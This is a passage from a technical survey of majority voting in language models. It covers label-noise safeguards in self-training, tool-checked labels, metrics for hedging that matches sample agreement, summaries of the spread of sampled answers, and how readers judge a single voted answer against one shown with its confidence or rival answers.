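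Several methods try to make the labels less self-reinforcing. TTCL takes its labels and confidence targets from a record of earlier votes. The record starts with the untrained model's votes and moves only 1% towards the newest votes after each pass. In the example with eight rounds, the target for the wrong answer would stay close to 0.40 while that answer's share of the current votes rose to 0.99. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as a label only when agreement is strong, which removes doubtful labels but keeps wrong answers that most samples agree on.

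*Co-rewarding* (2025) uses agreement across reworded versions of a question. With three Qwen models on the MATH set, the vote's accuracy fell sharply under plain majority training but stayed stable with this method. The method would not catch errors that persist across the rewordings. Lin and colleagues reduce the reward while labels are changing, give a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes, and skip some updates when a once-disputed answer has become dominant. For Qwen2.5-7B, these changes raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 15.6% to 24.1%, and average accuracy over four tests from 42.3% to 45.5%.

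### Checking labels with tools

All these safeguards still depend on the model's own answers. Liao and colleagues add outside evidence by having a second language model write a short program for each sample to recompute the answer, which a computer then runs. If the result matches the sample's answer, that sample counts as several votes, for example five. Three verified samples for the correct answer would then outweigh twelve unverified samples for a wrong one, by 15 votes to 12.

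This method beat training on plain votes in all 15 combinations of model and test. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME, from 48.9% to 50.9% on AMC and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. The smaller gains are within the variation between runs, and the five-point gain on AIME amounts to one and a half of its 30 problems. Verification changed the label on 12.9% of MATH-500 problems but only 5.4% of AIME problems. AIME had the most wrong majorities, so most of its wrong labels probably remained.

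The results depend on the quality of the checker. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was the model being trained, the checker judged only about 73% of samples correctly, and discarding every unverified sample worked less well than giving verified ones extra votes. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B checked its own samples, its accuracy on AIME reached only 16.7%, so most of the improvement for this model required a separate checker. A checker with half a billion parameters gave worse results than plain voting. It often wrote a program that only printed the proposed answer, which confirmed the answer without checking it.

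The difference can be much larger where an exact check exists. Liao and colleagues also used logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. A small Qwen model solved 52.1% of them before training, 48.6% after training on plain votes, and 78.5% when a logic solver checked the samples. Factual questions would need a tool that looks up sources, which they leave to future work.

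## How certain the chosen answer sounds to a reader

A system that returns only the winning answer can produce the same sentence after very different votes. The table shows two possible outcomes of sampling ten answers to the question about the Rosenblatt Award.

| | Divided vote | Unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| Michio Sugeno | 4 | 10 |
| Kazuo Tanaka | 3 | 0 |
| Linus Pauling | 3 | 0 |
| What the user reads | "Michio Sugeno received the award." | "Michio Sugeno received the award." |

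In the divided vote, six of the ten samples named someone other than Sugeno. If the model's probabilities for the three names are 40%, 30% and 30%, a second vote among ten new samples would choose Sugeno only about half the time, with ties broken at random. The user cannot tell from the sentence that the vote was divided or that a second vote might choose a different name.

The user also doesn't see the other answers, one of which may be correct, as Dean Koontz was in the vote on who wrote *Intensity*. A losing answer can matter even if it is probably wrong. If two medicines are safe to take together according to seven samples and dangerous according to three, a patient would want to know about the three.

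### Matching the wording to the agreement

One remedy is to make the sentence sound as certain as the samples are in agreement. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, call such wording faithful and measure it for each response:

faithfulness = 1 − average over claims of |decisiveness − confidence|

Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to the claim after reading only the response. Confidence is the fraction of 20 further samples that do not contradict the claim. This fraction is close to a vote share under the loosest grouping rule in the BSkyB example.

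"Michio Sugeno received the award" has a decisiveness of about 1, so its faithfulness is 1 after the unanimous vote and 0.4 after the divided one. If "It may have been Michio Sugeno, but I'm not sure" has a decisiveness of 0.4, its faithfulness is 0.4 after the unanimous vote and 1 after the divided one. Needless hedging and missing hedging both lower the score.

A model that is nearly always confident could get a high average just by sounding certain every time. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the responses into ten bins by confidence and give each bin equal weight. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), and a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5 on it.

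The tests covered five OpenAI and Google models, all now several generations old, on PopQA and Natural Questions. The scored answers came from greedy decoding, not from voting. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged, even when their samples disagreed, and cMFG was between 0.52 and 0.57. An instruction to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, but the hedges were only weakly related to the disagreement among samples.

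A model's cMFG can rise because it hedges more overall, even if it gets no better at choosing which answers to hedge. Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline for wording that ignores confidence, but a model that answered every question with a "maybe" of decisiveness 0.5 would score 0.75 if its confidence levels were spread evenly from 0 to 1. This is because the average distance between those levels and 0.5 is 0.25. The weak correlation between hedges and disagreement is better evidence than cMFG that the models hedged badly.

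Later tests gave similar scores. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on ten sets of questions in *MetaFaith*. Average cMFG was between 0.36 and 0.54 without a hedging instruction, and between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best prompt for each set. The second range is slightly inflated because they chose the best prompts using the same data. Their own prompts, which tell a model to reflect on its confidence, improved faithfulness by up to 61%. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts current leading models at 0.5 to 0.7. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) extends the measure to the steps of a chain of thought. It adapts the bins to the confidence levels that occur, because these levels often fall in a narrow range and would leave many fixed bins almost empty.

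### Whether models use hedges in their own way

These scores depend on what people understand by a hedge. A model might use "perhaps" differently from most people but still use it consistently, and then a reader could learn what it means. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this on 13 models and 11 sets of questions in the preprint *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* For each phrase, they averaged the agreement among samples over all the sentences in which the model used it. If "I think" averages 0.75 on one set of questions, a reader could take it to mean 75% agreement.

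The table shows how far such readings were from the actual agreement, both on new questions from the same set and on questions from other sets. The last column gives the standard deviation of the phrases' averages within a set, divided by their mean. A low value means different phrases stand for nearly the same level of agreement.

| Model | Error, same set | Error, other sets | Spread between phrases |
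|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

A reader who learned what GPT-5's phrases meant on one set of questions and relied on those meanings for another would misjudge the agreement among its sampled answers by 26 points on average. The errors were smaller for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its phrases hardly differed in meaning, so a reader could learn little from them.

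Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across sets. Much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Whether such a model hedges is much more informative than whether it chooses "perhaps" or "probably".

### When faithful wording is not calibrated

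Agreement among samples can differ from the chance that the answer is right, so wording that accurately reflects one can misstate the other. If the wording reflected agreement, an answer to a school mathematics problem with 60% of the votes would sound doubtful, even if such answers were almost always correct.

Liu and colleagues found signs of this conflict when they combined a hedging instruction with methods meant to bring confidence closer to accuracy. For GPT-4o mini on PopQA, cMFG fell from 0.57 to 0.13 with a method that weights tokens by relevance, and to 0.21 with a prompt that asks for facts and reflection first. Temperature scaling, which adjusts confidence with a single number, lowered it only to 0.53. A designer therefore has to decide whether an answer's wording should reflect agreement among the samples or the chance of being right.

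### Describing the whole spread of answers

A single hedge leaves out the other answers. A fuller response would name them, as in "Probably Michio Sugeno, but it could also be Kazuo Tanaka or Linus Pauling." *SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) tested whether models can summarize their own answers this way.

Their score measures whether a summary is as informative as the samples themselves:

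1. The model answers a question 50 times.
2. It answers again, and the researchers remove one word from the new answer.
3. A second model predicts the missing word after reading the 50 samples.
4. It predicts the word again after reading only the summary.
5. The score is the distance between the two sets of word probabilities, averaged over many words, answers and questions.

In the paper's example, the missing word is the surname of Australia's first prime minister. The second model gives "Barton" a probability of 0.78 after reading the samples and 0.70 after reading the summary, so the summary conveys slightly too little confidence. A perfect summary would score zero. In a comparison with human judgements, the score agreed with the majority of raters almost as well as individual raters agreed with one another.

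Kirchhof and colleagues tested 20 open models on 3,000 factual questions. The table shows scores for four of these models, multiplied by 1,000. Lower is better. The baseline is the greedy answer, which mentions no alternatives.

| Model | Greedy answer | Summary, unaided | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 10 samples | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 | 84 |
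| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 | 96 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 85 | 84 |

Without help, the models described their spread of answers no better than if they had given a single answer. The best unaided summary from any model beat its greedy answer by only two points, and four reasoning models also failed to describe their spread. But when the prompt included 20 of the model's own samples, the summary beat the greedy answer for 19 of the 20 models. The differences look small, but even people who wrote summaries from Qwen2.5 72B's samples scored only 90 on a subset of questions where the model scored 88.

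The unaided summaries often expressed uncertainty on the wrong questions. For Qwen2.5 72B, summaries written after reasoning listed several answers on 85% of the questions where the model's samples disagreed, but also on 67% of those where the samples all agreed. Training Qwen3 8B on 10,000 good summaries improved its results on the training questions but not on new ones.

This result favours systems that vote, because they already have the samples and need only one more response to summarise them. For short answers, a program could instead list how many samples gave each answer. A single answer hedged by the model doesn't show the reader how far the samples agreed.

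Summaries also include some correct answers that greedy answers miss. For Qwen2.5 72B, the correct answer appeared in 71.3% of greedy answers and 76.0% of summaries written from samples. The reader still has to pick the right answer from those listed, so this is not a 4.7-point gain in accuracy. Kirchhof and colleagues stress that their score measures how faithful a summary is to the model's answers, not whether those answers are true.

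### How readers respond to confident wording

Faithful wording helps only if people notice it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people in the United States each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The questions were multiple-choice items from MMLU or short trivia questions.

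The first experiment used the models' ordinary explanations. The table shows how well the models' internal confidence and the readers' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC.

| Model and questions | Model's confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple-choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple-choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

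The models' internal numbers contained useful information that was missing from their explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the answers were right.

In the second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. Readers trusted the answers less when the wording was less certain and more when the explanation was longer. Longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, though. Average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of certainty.

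Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. However, this simulation reused ratings already collected, so no reader had used a system whose hedges were consistently reliable. The readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, and most readers lacked the expertise to replace an answer they doubted.

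The study found that hedges lower readers' trust in model answers and that length raises it, and both effects probably apply to voted answers too. If a system shows the reasoning behind one winning sample, readers may trust the answer more because the reasoning is long, even if only four of ten samples agreed on it. The multiple-choice experiments come closest to voting, because readers saw the model's most probable option, which a vote over many samples would also return. But readers never saw a vote count or a rival answer, so the study doesn't establish how they would respond to either.

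### What to show the user

We can compare the displays on the divided vote, which Sugeno wins with four of the ten votes, and on a vote in which all ten samples wrongly name Tanaka. Suppose tests on labelled questions have shown that winners with four votes in ten are right 45% of the time, and unanimous winners are right 85% of the time.

| Display | Divided vote, winner correct | Unanimous vote, winner wrong |
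|---|---|---|
| Winner alone | "Michio Sugeno" | "Kazuo Tanaka" |
| Winner in faithful wording | "Perhaps Michio Sugeno, but I'm not sure" | "It was Kazuo Tanaka" |
| Winner with recalibrated probability | "Michio Sugeno (45%)" | "Kazuo Tanaka (85%)" |
| Winner with main rival | "Michio Sugeno, or possibly Kazuo Tanaka" | "Kazuo Tanaka" |

In the divided vote, every display warns the reader except the one that shows only the winner. The rival answer is the most useful addition for a reader who can look up both names. But Tanaka and Pauling have three votes each, so showing only one would be arbitrary, and a system should list both. It should not present their vote shares as probabilities of being right.

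Most of these displays fail when the samples all agree on a wrong answer. Because all ten answers were "Kazuo Tanaka", faithful wording makes that name sound certain and gets a perfect faithfulness score. A hedge would have served the reader better but scored worse. The display also has no rival answer to show, and a reader used to seeing one when the model is uncertain may be reassured by its absence. Even a full summary of the samples would leave out Sugeno, since his name appears in none of them.

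A reader could mistake "ten out of ten samples agree" for ten independent confirmations. Only the recalibrated probability leaves some doubt about a unanimous answer, although it is the same 85% for every such answer. Wording such as "in tests, 85% of answers like this were right" would make clear where the number comes from.

The probability and the other answers can also appear together, as in "Michio Sugeno (45%). Other answers: Kazuo Tanaka, Linus Pauling." This takes little extra space and no extra samples. When all the samples agree, there are no other answers to list, so the reader sees only the 85% probability. A reader who can't accept about one mistake in seven then has to check the name against an outside source.
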